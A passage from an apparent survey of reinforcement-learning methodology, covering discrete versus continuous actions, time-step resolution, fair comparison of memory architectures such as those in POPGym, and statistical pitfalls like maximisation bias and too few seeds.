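| Energy: a² | b/2, limited to the range −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The agent needs two actions in the first case, three in the second and a continuous range in the third. With the energy penalty and b = 0.6, the best push is 0.3, which yields 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. An agent that can only choose −1 or 1 gets at most 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A small energy penalty can therefore make action resolution matter in a task where it otherwise wouldn't. The argument assumes continuous time and no randomness, so it is approximate for simulated robots.

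Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy in four algorithms with one that chooses only −1 or 1 in each action dimension. The algorithms were PPO, SAC, MPO (another method that learns from stored experience) and DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment from images. On most tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and mechanical systems, the agents limited to −1 and 1 did about as well as the originals. On several of these tasks, the Gaussian agents also learned to choose mostly extreme actions.

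The exceptions mostly fit the theory. In one cart-pole task, the agent has to swing the pole up and then balance it, and the reward penalizes large actions. The two-action agents swung the pole up quickly but then incurred the penalty at every step, because they couldn't use smaller pushes to balance it.

A two-action agent might match a Gaussian agent's score only because better exploration makes up for the reward it loses through lack of precision. Seyde and colleagues tested this by training new agents to copy an already trained Gaussian agent, which removes the need to discover rewards. The two-action copies did about as well as the Gaussian copies on every task except Humanoid, a simulated human body, so most of these tasks need little precision.

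### Coarse actions and exploration

A short list makes random exploration more forceful. If an agent picks at random from K evenly spaced actions that include −1 and 1, the variance of its action is

(K + 1) / (3(K − 1))

The variance of an action chosen uniformly at random from evenly spaced values between -1 and 1 is 1 for two actions, 0.67 for three, 0.4 for eleven and 0.33 for a continuous range. The variance with two actions is three times that with a continuous range, which can be enough for a car to reach new places instead of jittering near its start.

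An action cost makes the difference larger. Seyde and colleagues made the rewards of three tasks rare and then added an energy cost. The Gaussian agents, and agents with the actions −1, 0 and 1, learned to stay nearly still and got a return of about 0. The two-action agents couldn't avoid the cost by doing nothing, so they kept moving until they found the reward, and they solved the tasks.

A list of actions can thus be good for exploring but poor for the final policy. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) tried to get both good exploration and a good final policy by starting DecQN with two actions per dimension and adding values between them during training, for a total of 3, then 5 and finally 9. They added an energy penalty of 0.1 or 0.5 times the sum of the squared actions, so an agent limited to −1 and 1 received the maximum penalty at every step. The growing agent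 ended with better policies than an agent with two fixed actions and explored better than an agent with nine.

Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, looked more closely at where the benefit comes from. Their agent starts with three actions per dimension and grows to nine. They compared it with the same agent given all nine from the start, using five seeds:

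| Task | Starts with 3 actions | Starts with 9 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fish Swim | 718 | 722 |
| Hopper Hop | 254 | 252 |
| Quadruped Walk | 927 | 818 |
| Walker Run | 713 | 684 |

The lower averages in the last two rows come from three failed runs out of ten. The other seven did about as well as the runs with three actions. Starting with a short list therefore made training more reliable in this experiment but didn't improve a typical run. The best starting length also varied between tasks. With three seeds, starting from five or seven actions raised the return on Walker Run and lowered it on Hopper Hop.

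Nooranbakht and colleagues meant to add new actions only next to ones with high estimated values, but this restriction made no difference. The rule allowed new actions next to any action whose estimated value was within 15 per cent of the best, and the estimates for the nine actions in a dimension typically differed by only 0.5 to 2.9 per cent of their mean.

Other design choices mattered more than the action list. Having the agent explore by weighting its choices by estimated value, instead of occasionally acting at random, lowered the return by 23 to 100 per cent. The new agent also beat the original growing agent on six of eight tasks, but it updated its network eight times as often, so its lead is weak evidence about action lists. The ablations didn't include an agent that keeps three actions throughout, which would show whether growing the list helps.

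### Discretised PPO

PPO works with either kind of action, so researchers can compare the two without switching algorithms. Tang and Agrawal trained PPO agents with a Gaussian policy and with lists of 7, 11 or 15 actions per dimension. The table gives average returns on four simulated robots after 10 million steps. The discrete results use the best of the three lists for each robot.

| Robot | Gaussian | Discrete |
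|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,500 | 3,390 |
| Ant | 4,445 | 3,256 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,598 | 4,824 |
| Humanoid | 3,905 | 5,119 |

The discrete policy did much better than the Gaussian policy on two robots, worse on Ant and about the same on Walker2D. The comparison slightly favours the discrete policy because it uses the best of three lists, and no similar choice was made for the Gaussian policy.

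Discretisation can only reduce precision, so the gains must come from something else, perhaps the shape of the policy. A policy over a list of actions can favour two separate actions and avoid those between them, which a Gaussian policy cannot do because it has only one peak. In a one-step task whose reward has two peaks, Tang and Agrawal found that four of five Gaussian agents got stuck on a suboptimal policy, while all five agents with a list of 11 actions found the best reward.

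The discrete policy's larger size might also explain its gain, because it needs more outputs and therefore more parameters. Tang and Agrawal tested this by doubling the width of the Gaussian agent's network. On Humanoid, its return fell from 3,766 to 3,221 in these shorter runs, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gain there. On Ant, the wider network did better.

When they varied K more widely, 7 to 15 actions worked best. Two actions did drastically worse, and 50 did only slightly worse. They attribute the decline at high K to noise in PPO's updates. In a simplified model, the variance of this noise at the start of training is proportional to (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two actions, 0.91 for 11 and 0.98 for 50, so most of the increase occurs by 11 actions.

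The failure with two actions seems to contradict the success of bang-bang PPO in 2021. The two experiments used different robots and reward rules. An effort penalty could explain part of the difference, but may not explain all of it. *StaQ* (2025), which uses another algorithm, found that extreme actions alone worked rather well in most of its simulated-robot tasks. Finer lists of actions improved results further on all of them except Humanoid.

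*Distributions as Actions* (2025) compares discrete and continuous actions more directly, by running the same 20 environments with continuous actions and with seven evenly spaced choices per dimension. PPO and the paper's own algorithm each did about equally well in both versions. Seven choices per dimension therefore seem to be enough on these benchmarks for agents that can use either kind of action. The comparison had to leave out DQN because Humanoid's 17 dimensions give 7¹⁷, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, joint actions.

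When the actions are given as a list, the network also has to learn their order, for example that 0.2 is closer to 0.4 than to −1. Tang and Agrawal built this order into the policy's outputs without changing the list. The return on Humanoid rose from 5,119 to 6,018, but the return on HalfCheetah, where results varied widely between runs, fell from 4,824 to 3,477. Two agents with identical actions can therefore differ as much as a discrete agent and a continuous one.

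### Two ready-made pairs

Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, offers some tasks in both a discrete and a continuous version. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it gains enough speed to climb the hill on the right. The two versions look like a natural test of action resolution, but the documentation for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* and for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* shows how much else differs:

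| | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | left, none, right | any value from −1 to 1 |
| Reward per step | −1 | −0.1 × action² |
| Reward at the goal | none | 100 |
| Strength of a full push | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Position of the goal | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Longest episode | 200 steps | 999 steps |

The rewards alone make the two versions different problems. In the discrete version, an agent that misses the goal gets −200 whatever it does. In the continuous version, an agent that misses the goal gets 0 if it never pushes and −99.9 if it pushes at full power throughout, so until it finds the goal, it learns to do nothing, much like a DQN agent in deep sea. A failure in the continuous version may therefore come from poor exploration rather than from continuous actions.

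The best policies also differ. The discrete version rewards speed. In the continuous version, a car that reached the goal in 100 steps at full power would earn 100 − 10 = 90, while one that took 300 steps at half power would earn 100 − 7.5 = 92.5, so the slower car scores higher if rewards are not discounted. The continuous version is also easier because it has a stronger engine, a nearer goal and a longer time limit.

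A researcher could give the two versions the same reward by using MO-Gymnasium, a related library that reports each part of the reward separately. Its *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* has a time penalty of 1 per step and a fuel penalty equal to the squared action. Its *MO-Mountaincar* has the same time penalty, plus a penalty of 1 for pushing left and another for pushing right. For the actions −1, 0 and 1, these last two penalties add up to the squared action. The researcher would still have to check that the engine, the goal and the time limit match.

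Lunar Lander provides a better pair of discrete and continuous versions. The agent lands a spacecraft with a main engine and two side engines, and Gym's *Lunar Lander*, the source file from Gymnasium's predecessor, contains both versions in one environment. The documentation for Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* justifies the discrete version by Pontryagin's principle, which implies that an engine should run at full throttle or be off. This agrees with the fuel row in the table of costs. The environment penalizes fuel use, and MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous* lists separate penalties for the main and side engines.

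Switching from discrete to continuous actions gives the agent new combinations of engines as well as finer control. The discrete agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine or fire the right engine. The continuous agent controls the main and side engines through two separate numbers, so it can use both at once. A coarse version of its controls would combine two settings for the main engine (off and on) with three for the side engines (left, off and right), making six actions. The discrete agent lacks two of these, firing the main engine together with the left or the right one. If the continuous agent lands better, the reason may be these two combinations rather than partial throttle.

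*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) avoids this problem. It starts from the continuous version of each environment, including Lunar Lander, and divides every dimension into equal bins.

### Resolution in time

Researchers can also discretise time by deciding how often the agent acts. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that Q-learning methods fail to learn when the time steps become very short, even if the set of actions stays the same.

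A single action matters less when it lasts for less time. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then playing as well as possible. Suppose the state is worth 50 and a wrong action loses reward at a rate of 1 per second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the wrong action has a value of about 49.9 and the right one 50. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the values are 49.999 and 50. The network's errors can easily hide such a small difference, and as the step length approaches zero, Q stops depending on the action at all. One remedy is to learn the difference in value between actions divided by the step length, which stays at 1 in this example.

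Shorter steps also weaken random exploration. If an agent picks −1 or 1 at random at every step, its average push over one second has a standard deviation of 0.32 with 10 steps and 0.03 with 1,000. With 1,000 steps, the pushes nearly cancel out and the robot hardly moves. The discount factor has to change too. At 10 steps per second, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward one second away to 0.90 of its value. At 100 steps per second, the same γ reduces it to 0.37, and γ would have to be about 0.999 to keep it at 0.90.

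Short time steps can also make up for coarse actions. An agent that chooses 1 on 65 per cent of steps and −1 on the rest produces an average push of 0.3. If the steps are short, a heavy robot responds mainly to that average. Seyde and colleagues suggest this as one reason bang-bang control works so well in simulation. Switching doesn't avoid an energy penalty, though. If the penalty is the square of the action, the agent incurs 1 at every step, compared with 0.09 for a steady push of 0.3.

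How well the switching averages out depends on what the actions control. An action that sets an acceleration changes the position gradually, but one that sets a velocity moves the robot at once. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde and colleagues found that two-action control was poorly suited to a robot arm with velocity commands, and that their agent performed well only after its list of actions had grown. An agent whose list grew from 9 to 65 actions per dimension did better than one that kept 9.

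Sampling a curve more often can also make its binned values harder to predict. *FAST* (2025), which introduces a way to encode robot actions for imitation learning, includes a small test with no robot and no reward. A transformer sees four points and has to predict the curve that passes through them, one binned value at a time. The transformer's predictions got worse as the researchers sampled the same curve more often, because neighbouring values were so strongly correlated.

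For example, suppose a curve rises from −1 to 1 in one second and the bins are 0.02 wide. With 25 samples, the curve moves four bins between samples, so the model has to predict where it is going. With 800 samples, the curve moves only an eighth of a bin, and a model that always repeats the last value is right seven times in eight. Training then does little to teach the model the shape of the curve, even though the bins are the same width.

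*FAST* solves this by encoding a whole stretch of the curve as a sum of cosine waves. A smooth curve needs only a few waves however often the researcher samples it, and the transformer's predictions stayed good at every sampling rate. The transformer learned from correct examples, so the test measures prediction and can't show how an agent would explore.

### Changing only the action set

A clean comparison of discrete and continuous actions uses one continuous environment, as with environment twins. A short piece of code between the agent and the environment converts each action in a discrete list to a number between −1 and 1. The physics, rewards, observations, step length and time limit then stay the same for every list.

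Lists of 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 evenly spaced actions, including the end points, work well because each list contains every action in the shorter ones, so the best possible score can't fall as the list grows. To keep the number of parameters constant, the agent's network can have 65 outputs per dimension throughout, with the unavailable ones blocked, as in *Growing Q-Networks*. The training algorithm and its settings should also stay the same, unless the researcher tunes them equally thoroughly for every list.

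The target task from the start of this section suits this design because the best possible average reward is known exactly for each number of actions. With the end points included, it is −0.083 for 3 actions, −0.021 for 5 and about −0.00008 for 65. An agent with 65 actions that averages −0.03 does worse than a perfect agent with 5, so its problem is learning to use the actions it has. A Gaussian agent's greater precision can gain it at most 0.00008 over the best 65-action agent, so any larger lead over a 65-action agent must come from how the two agents learn.

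A second version of the task, used as a control, changes the reward to a × x, so the best action is always 1 for a positive target and −1 for a negative one. The ceiling is then 0.5 for every list, and extra precision doesn't help. If the score still falls as the list grows from 3 to 65 actions, the cause must be the difficulty of exploring and learning with more actions.

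## Comparing agent architectures fairly

If a transformer scores higher than an LSTM trained in the same maze, the transformer may have better memory, but it may also have more parameters, access to earlier observations, better learning settings or longer training. A fair comparison would hold these other factors equal and use the same training algorithm. In practice, equalizing one factor often makes another unequal.

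### Matching size, context and training

The size of a memory model can mean its number of parameters or its state size, which is how many numbers it carries from one step to the next. *POPGym* capped the state size at 256 for every model. A GRU with 256 units and 128 inputs computes three lists of 256 numbers at each step (two gates and a candidate), which takes 3 × 256 × (128 + 256), or about 295,000 weights. Some other models in the study keep a 16 × 16 matrix, which is also 256 numbers. In its simplest form, such a model computes three lists of 16 numbers from the same 128 inputs, two for writing to the matrix and one for reading from it, which takes 3 × 16 × 128 = 6,144 weights. The GRU has about 48 times as many parameters for the same state size.

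The researchers considered enlarging the matrix to 256 × 256 to reduce this difference. They decided against it because the matrix could then have stored every observation in an episode (64 numbers for each of up to 1,024 steps), while the GRU would still have had to compress and forget. They concede that there is "no clear axis for a truly fair comparison".

Tao and colleagues matched parameter counts instead. When their agents saw robots as images, they chose the transformer's width so that it had as many parameters as an agent with a 512-unit GRU. But the transformer kept 220 numbers per layer for each of the last 128 steps, a total of 56,320 across its two layers. With only 512 numbers, like the GRU, it could have kept about one past step.

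Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training each agent for the same number of steps rather than episodes. They imagine one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and plays well in its second, and another that finds the goal after 100 steps but improves slowly. The first agent seems to learn much faster when training is counted in episodes, but its first episode gave it about 100 times as much experience. Agents trained for equal steps can still use different amounts of computing time, because a recurrent network has to process a sequence one step at a time.

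The limit on episode length also affects results. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The algorithm looked much better and more consistent with the shorter limits, which cap how badly an agent can score when it doesn't reach the goal.

Training every model with the same algorithm is easy, but the ranking may hold only for that algorithm. *POPGym* trained 13 models with PPO, and all of them earned nearly the same reward on games such as Autoencode and Battleship. The paper suggests that PPO may have been the bottleneck.

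Which quantity to match across agents depends on the purpose of the comparison. A designer who needs an agent for a robot with little onboard memory should match state size, while a designer with a fixed computing budget should match training time. If the same model performs best both when parameters are matched and when state size is matched, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

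### POPGym's comparison of 13 models

*POPGym* was the largest comparison of memory models in reinforcement learning when it appeared in 2023. It compared 13 models, two of them without memory, on 15 environments at three levels of difficulty. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 1,755, and nearly all were 15 million steps long. A run's score is the highest average reward per episode it reached during training, on a scale from −1 to 1.

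| Model | What it keeps of the past | All environments | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | gated recurrent state | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN | recurrent state in which each unit sees only its own past value | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | gated recurrent state | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network | plain recurrent state | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| TCN | the last 4 steps, read by sliding filters | 0.233 | 0.219 |
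| LMU | a compressed record of the last 64 steps, plus a recurrent state | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Frame stacking | the last 4 observations | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| FART | a matrix | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| FWP | a matrix | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| MLP | nothing | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| DNC | memory locations it can overwrite | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| Positional MLP | nothing, but it sees the step number | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| S4D | a state-space model's state | −0.180 | −0.119 |

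The GRU performed best, and the researchers recommend it when performance is the priority. For efficiency, they recommend the Elman network, which did about as well as the LSTM with fewer parameters and less computer memory. Several newer models that had beaten the LSTM and GRU in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, did worse than both in this comparison.

The agent without memory got the highest score in almost all the mazes. In the hardest exploration maze, it scored 0.858 and the LSTM scored −0.206. An agent can explore many mazes by following a wall, which takes no memory. A memory model can also make a task harder to learn, as the negative memory biases in POPGym Arcade showed. Without the mazes, the GRU's lead over the IndRNN shrinks from 0.090 to 0.024, and the Elman network falls clearly behind the LSTM. Both recommendations therefore depend partly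 on tasks that hardly test memory.

The agent that sees the step number is a useful control. On the easy level of Battleship, it had the best average of all 13 models, −0.226 against −0.320 for the GRU, though its scores varied a lot between runs. This version of the game penalizes firing at the same square twice. An agent that knows the step number can avoid the penalty without remembering anything, by firing at a different square on each step.

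The models at the bottom of the table may have scored poorly because of how they were trained. S4D was unstable and often crashed, and the DNC trained for only 10 million steps. Tuning each model wasn't feasible, so they all used the same learning settings, found by trial and error on two of the tasks. S5, a later state-space model, did very well in the Endless T-Maze, so S4D's last place is weak evidence about state-space models in general.

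### Network width, parallel environments and tuning

Tao and colleagues tested two settings that affect the score without changing the kind of memory an agent has. One was network width. In the walker experiment described earlier, each increase in width raised the return, but by less than the previous increase.

The number of copies of the environment in which an agent trains at once can also affect its score. In a small maze with a new start and goal in each episode, agents trained in 256 copies generally did better than agents trained in 64, using five seeds and the same total number of steps. At the suite's default of 128 steps per copy between rounds of updates, each round uses 8,192 steps with 64 copies and 32,768 with 256. Over ten million steps, the agent therefore goes through about 1,221 rounds with 64 copies but only 305 with 256, though the larger batches make each update less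 noisy. If one team trains an LSTM in 64 copies and another trains a transformer in 256, this difference alone could decide which scores higher.

Tao and colleagues recommend fixing general settings such as these for each environment, but tuning settings that depend more on the algorithm, such as the learning rate, separately for each agent. In Battleship, the best learning rate they found was 0.0025 for the GRU agent and 0.000025 for Transformer-XL. Any shared rate would have been far from the best one for at least one agent, so giving agents identical settings doesn't make a comparison fair.

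Equal tuning effort is also hard to define. In the T-maze, Tao and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the GRU and transformer agents and 54 for the λ-discrepancy agent, which has two more settings to tune. The more combinations a researcher tries, the more likely one is to get a high score by luck, which Patterson and colleagues call maximisation bias.

Suppose all combinations of settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average over five seeds then has a standard error of about 0.045. The best of 24 such averages will be about 0.09 too high, and the best of 54 about 0.10 too high. If a researcher tunes a new agent over 24 combinations and runs an identical baseline only once at its default settings, the new agent will seem about 0.09 better.

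The usual remedy is to choose the settings using a few seeds and then measure the score with new ones. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen settings, but they may not be the best ones, so the result can understate what the agent can do. Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning, several times to see how much the outcome depends on which settings are chosen.

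### Choosing a checkpoint

Maximisation bias also arises when researchers save an agent at several points in training and report only the best checkpoint's score. Suppose an agent never learns a T-maze and guesses at the junction. If the researcher saves 20 checkpoints and tests each on 100 new episodes, a typical checkpoint will turn correctly about 50 times, but the best will do so about 59 times. If the researcher tested that checkpoint on another 100 episodes, it would score about 50.

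Shchendrigin and colleagues report the success rate of a selected checkpoint on 100 validation episodes. The word "validation" suggests that they also used these episodes to select the checkpoint. If so, their middling scores are probably a little too high. Their perfect scores are more reliable, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would succeed in all 100 episodes only about 3 times in 100,000.

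The scores in *POPGym* have a similar bias, since each one is the best of roughly 229 batches of training. They also don't show whether performance later collapsed, because an agent that learns a task and then forgets it keeps its highest score.

### How many runs separate two agents

Two runs of the same agent can end very differently because the starting weights, the random actions and the environment's randomness all vary with the seed. Suppose agent A solves a maze in 7 of 10 runs and agent B in 4 of 10. To judge whether this is good evidence that A is better, we need to know how often two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large.

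Agent A solved the maze in 7 of its 10 runs and agent B in 4 of its 10, making 11 successes in 20 runs. If the agents are equally good, all 184,756 ways of assigning 10 of the 20 runs to A are equally likely. A gets exactly 7 successes in 27,720 of these, 8 in 5,940, 9 in 495 and 10 in 11. A therefore gets at least 7 successes in 34,166 of them, or 18.5 per cent. B is equally likely to lead by as much, so the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is p = 0.37.

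Researchers usually conclude that two agents differ only if p is below 0.05. The p-value here is well above that, but this doesn't show that the agents are equally good. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −12 to +72 percentage points.

With ten runs each, 9 successes against 3 would give p = 0.02. With 30 runs each, the original proportions (21 against 12) would give about 0.04. When runs are scored pass or fail, three each are never enough, because even 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 gives p = 0.1.

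### Confidence intervals and rare failures

When the result is a score, researchers often report the average over n runs with a confidence interval. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval is

average ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier t is 4.30 for 3 runs, 2.26 for 10 and 1.96 for 1,000. On the hardest level of Repeat First in *POPGym*, the LSTM averaged 0.275 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.677. Its interval is 0.275 ± 1.68, which covers the whole range of possible scores. The GRU averaged 0.940 with a standard deviation of 0.012, for an interval of only ±0.03.

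Some papers report the standard error, s/√n, without the multiplier that would turn it into a confidence interval. Shchendrigin and colleagues do this with five seeds, for which the 95 per cent interval is 2.8 times as wide. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors.

Reinforcement-learning scores often don't follow a bell curve. In PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of these failures. When that happens, the average is too high and the confidence interval is too narrow.

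A common alternative is the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The researcher draws n scores at random from the n original scores, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After doing this about 10,000 times, the researcher uses the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages as the interval. But the bootstrap can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the original runs. In PuddleWorld, the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

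They also recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains, for example, 90 per cent of individual runs. If an agent is very unreliable, its tolerance interval stays wide as runs accumulate, whereas the width of a confidence interval shrinks towards zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Extreme scores affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean, and it gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median, so researchers need fewer runs to detect an improvement. It is still used, for example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals across Atari games and modified versions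 of them.

In a single small environment, the interquartile mean can hide the failures a researcher is looking for. Suppose six of an agent's eight runs score 0.9 and two score 0. The ordinary mean is 0.675, but the interquartile mean drops both failures and gives 0.9, the same as for an agent that always scores 0.9. Patterson and colleagues found rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including Cliff World, where a few agents learned to jump off the cliff in every episode. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across many environments, some of which may be trivial or nearly impossible for every agent.

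### Benchmarks and diagnostic sweeps

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argue that reliable benchmark comparisons often take more computation than researchers have available. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how often an ordinary comparison would be misleading. When all environments were weighted equally, bootstrap confidence intervals were reliable only with at least 100 seeds per environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

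Running *POPGym* with 100 seeds instead of three would take 58,500 runs. At two hours each, they would take about 13 years on one consumer graphics card.

For Jordan and colleagues, a more basic limitation is that a benchmark shows which algorithm did best but not why. They found benchmark comparisons in 131 of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, but only 51 contained an experiment on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing.

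In their own example, the researchers had agents explore a grid of four rooms with two goals. They measured how close each agent's policy came to the best one from every cell, as well as its return from the start. Agents that began some episodes in rarely visited cells improved their policy across much more of the grid, which the return from the start alone would not have shown. None of the agents came close to the best policy everywhere, which suggested a further experiment on the learning rate.

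A diagnostic sweep is closer to a scientific test than to a leaderboard, because it shows where one agent starts to fail instead of ranking several by average score. Performance often drops so sharply at that point that a few seeds are enough to detect the change. If an agent solves a corridor of 100 steps in all ten runs and one of 250 steps in none, p is about 0.00001. With the same all-or-none result in five runs at each length, p would still be about 0.008.

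Sweeps can still mislead. Testing whether one agent fails at a longer corridor than another means ranking them again, and a small difference may take many seeds to confirm. A sweep also involves many comparisons. If a researcher compares two equally good agents at 20 corridor lengths and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a real difference, about one length will show a false difference on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.0025, guards against this but requires more runs.

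Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check whether an idea still works outside controlled experiments. This check could use fewer runs because the claims based on it would be weaker.

### Why rankings change between environments

*Can we hop in general?* (2024) argues that researchers need to establish more clearly what their benchmarks represent. The scores in *POPGym* show why this matters for memory models, since each of these four tasks has a different winner among the four models:

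| Task and level | What the agent must keep | GRU | LSTM | LMU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First, hard | the first value, throughout the episode | 0.940 | 0.275 | −0.406 | −0.457 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | a moving list of recent values | −0.315 | −0.284 | 0.789 | −0.478 |
| Count Recall, easy | running counts | 0.177 | 0.509 | −0.214 | −0.385 |
| Concentration, easy | the positions of cards | −0.039 | −0.080 | −0.057 | 0.253 |

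The reversal between the GRU and the LMU fits their designs. In Repeat First, a GRU can store the first value and keep its update gate nearly closed from then on. The value soon drops out of the LMU's record of the last 64 steps, so the LMU has to learn to hold it in its recurrent state. In Repeat Previous, the agent must always report what it saw a fixed number of steps ago. The LMU's record updates automatically at each step, while a GRU has to learn to move every stored value along.

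The T-maze experiments show a similar reversal. Transformers do better than LSTMs in the Passive T-Maze and worse in the Endless T-Maze. These results are compatible because the tasks place different demands on the agent.

An average over many tasks depends on which tasks are included. Adding more tasks like Repeat Previous would raise the LMU's ranking without any change to the model. Games with many modified versions can also dominate an average, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* averages the versions of each game first. Jordan and colleagues tested a method that weights the environments so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weighting favours it. This made the averages more uncertain, and finding the best algorithm could then take 1,000 seeds or more.

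Even a well-chosen average can be a poor guide for a particular use. For example, the GRU ranks first overall and the LMU sixth, but that ranking would mislead a designer whose agent must recall what happened a fixed number of steps ago.

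## What a success or a failure shows about what an agent can learn

An agent can fail a task for at least four reasons:

- The architecture can't represent the solution, so no choice of weights would solve the task.
- A good choice of weights exists, but training doesn't find it.
- The agent never reaches the reward, so it has nothing to learn from.
- Training stops too early.

A failure reflects a limit of the architecture only when the architecture cannot represent the solution. The score can be the same in all four cases, so a researcher needs further experiments to tell them apart.

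### Controls for a failure

The table shows what each control would typically find.

| Cause of the failure | Solution built by hand | Supervised training | Denser reward | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture can't represent it | none exists | fails | fails | fails |
| Training doesn't find it | exists | often fails | may fail | fails |
| Agent never reaches the reward | exists | succeeds | succeeds | may succeed eventually |
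| Training stops too early | exists | succeeds | succeeds sooner | succeeds |

A researcher can show that an architecture can represent a solution by choosing the weights by hand. Take a single recurrent unit without gates, as in an Elman network:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + 5cₜ)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The input c is 1 for a right cue, −1 for a left cue and 0 in the rest of the corridor. After a right cue, h starts at almost 1 and settles at about 0.96, where it stays however long the corridor is. After a left cue, it settles at about −0.96, so the agent only has to turn according to the sign of h. An Elman network can therefore hold a cue through a long corridor, and Bakker's must have failed in long corridors for some other reason.

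The same unit shows why training may not find this solution. Near 0.96 the tanh curve is almost flat, so a small change in h shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The error signal used in training shrinks at the same rate as it passes back through the steps, so less than a ten-millionth of it is left after ten steps.

A solution may exist even if a researcher can't build one by hand. Showing that none exists takes a proof, such as the proof of the M/K limit on what an agent with M memory values can do.

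When an agent fails, a researcher can use supervised learning to train the same network to predict the correct actions from recorded sequences of observations. The network then doesn't have to explore or learn from delayed reward. If it succeeds, the architecture can represent the solution and gradient training can find it, so the original failure came from learning by reward. The recordings should include the failing agent's own episodes, because an untrained agent wanders and has to remember the cue for longer than an expert would.

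A denser reward, such as a small bonus for each step towards the junction, helps an agent that never reaches the goal. But it also makes it easier to work out which actions were good, so the agent's success doesn't show whether its problem was exploration or credit assignment. Changing only the exploration is a cleaner test. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, did this in Bakker's T-maze to study memory alone. When their agent took a random action, it went right, towards the junction, half the time and in each other direction a sixth of the time. In a 50-step corridor, an agent that always acted at random would then reach the junction after about 150 steps on average, compared with about 5,100 if all four directions were equally likely.

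Longer training can help an agent that explores poorly as well as one that has had too little training. In deep sea with N = 20, extending random play from 10,000 episodes to a million raises the chance of finding the reward at least once from about 1 per cent to 61 per cent. A researcher who extends the training should therefore also count how often the agent reached the reward. If the agent reached it regularly and still didn't improve, exploration is probably not the problem.

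### Failures that look worse than they are

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* argues that sparse rewards caused GTrXL's failure in the Endless T-Maze. Its evidence is that GTrXL succeeded in the easiest version of Color-Cubes, where rewards and penalties are regular. This is weak evidence because Color-Cubes is a different task. Adding regular rewards to the maze itself would be a better test.

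The success rate also hides partial progress. In mazes with three or five corridors, GTrXL and Stable Hadamard Memory typically got through all but one corridor. With five corridors, that takes four correct turns in a row, which an agent that guessed would manage only 1 time in 16. So these agents had learned something about following the latest cue, although most of their episodes counted as failures.

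Sometimes an architecture that fails on a hard task can learn it when easier versions are mixed in. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained their agent, ALER, on MiniGrid-Memory without runes. On the largest grid, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between the two objects. With random corridor lengths, its success rate was 98 per cent, so it must have solved most of the long corridors too. The short ones probably gave it early successes to learn from.

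The observability gap and memory bias can also help diagnose a failure. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found two memory models with almost the same average partial-view return, 0.469 for a gated delta network and 0.471 for MinGRU. The delta network was better at recovering hidden information, with an observability gap smaller by 0.090, but it was harder to train, with a memory bias more negative by 0.091.

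Wang and colleagues then varied the size of memory models in Battleship and MineSweeper, using three seeds. A larger recurrent state tended to reduce the gap, perhaps because a small state gives different histories the same summary. Too many memory layers tended to worsen the bias. A larger state is therefore worth trying when the gap is large, and a smaller model when the bias is strongly negative.

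### Passing without the intended ability

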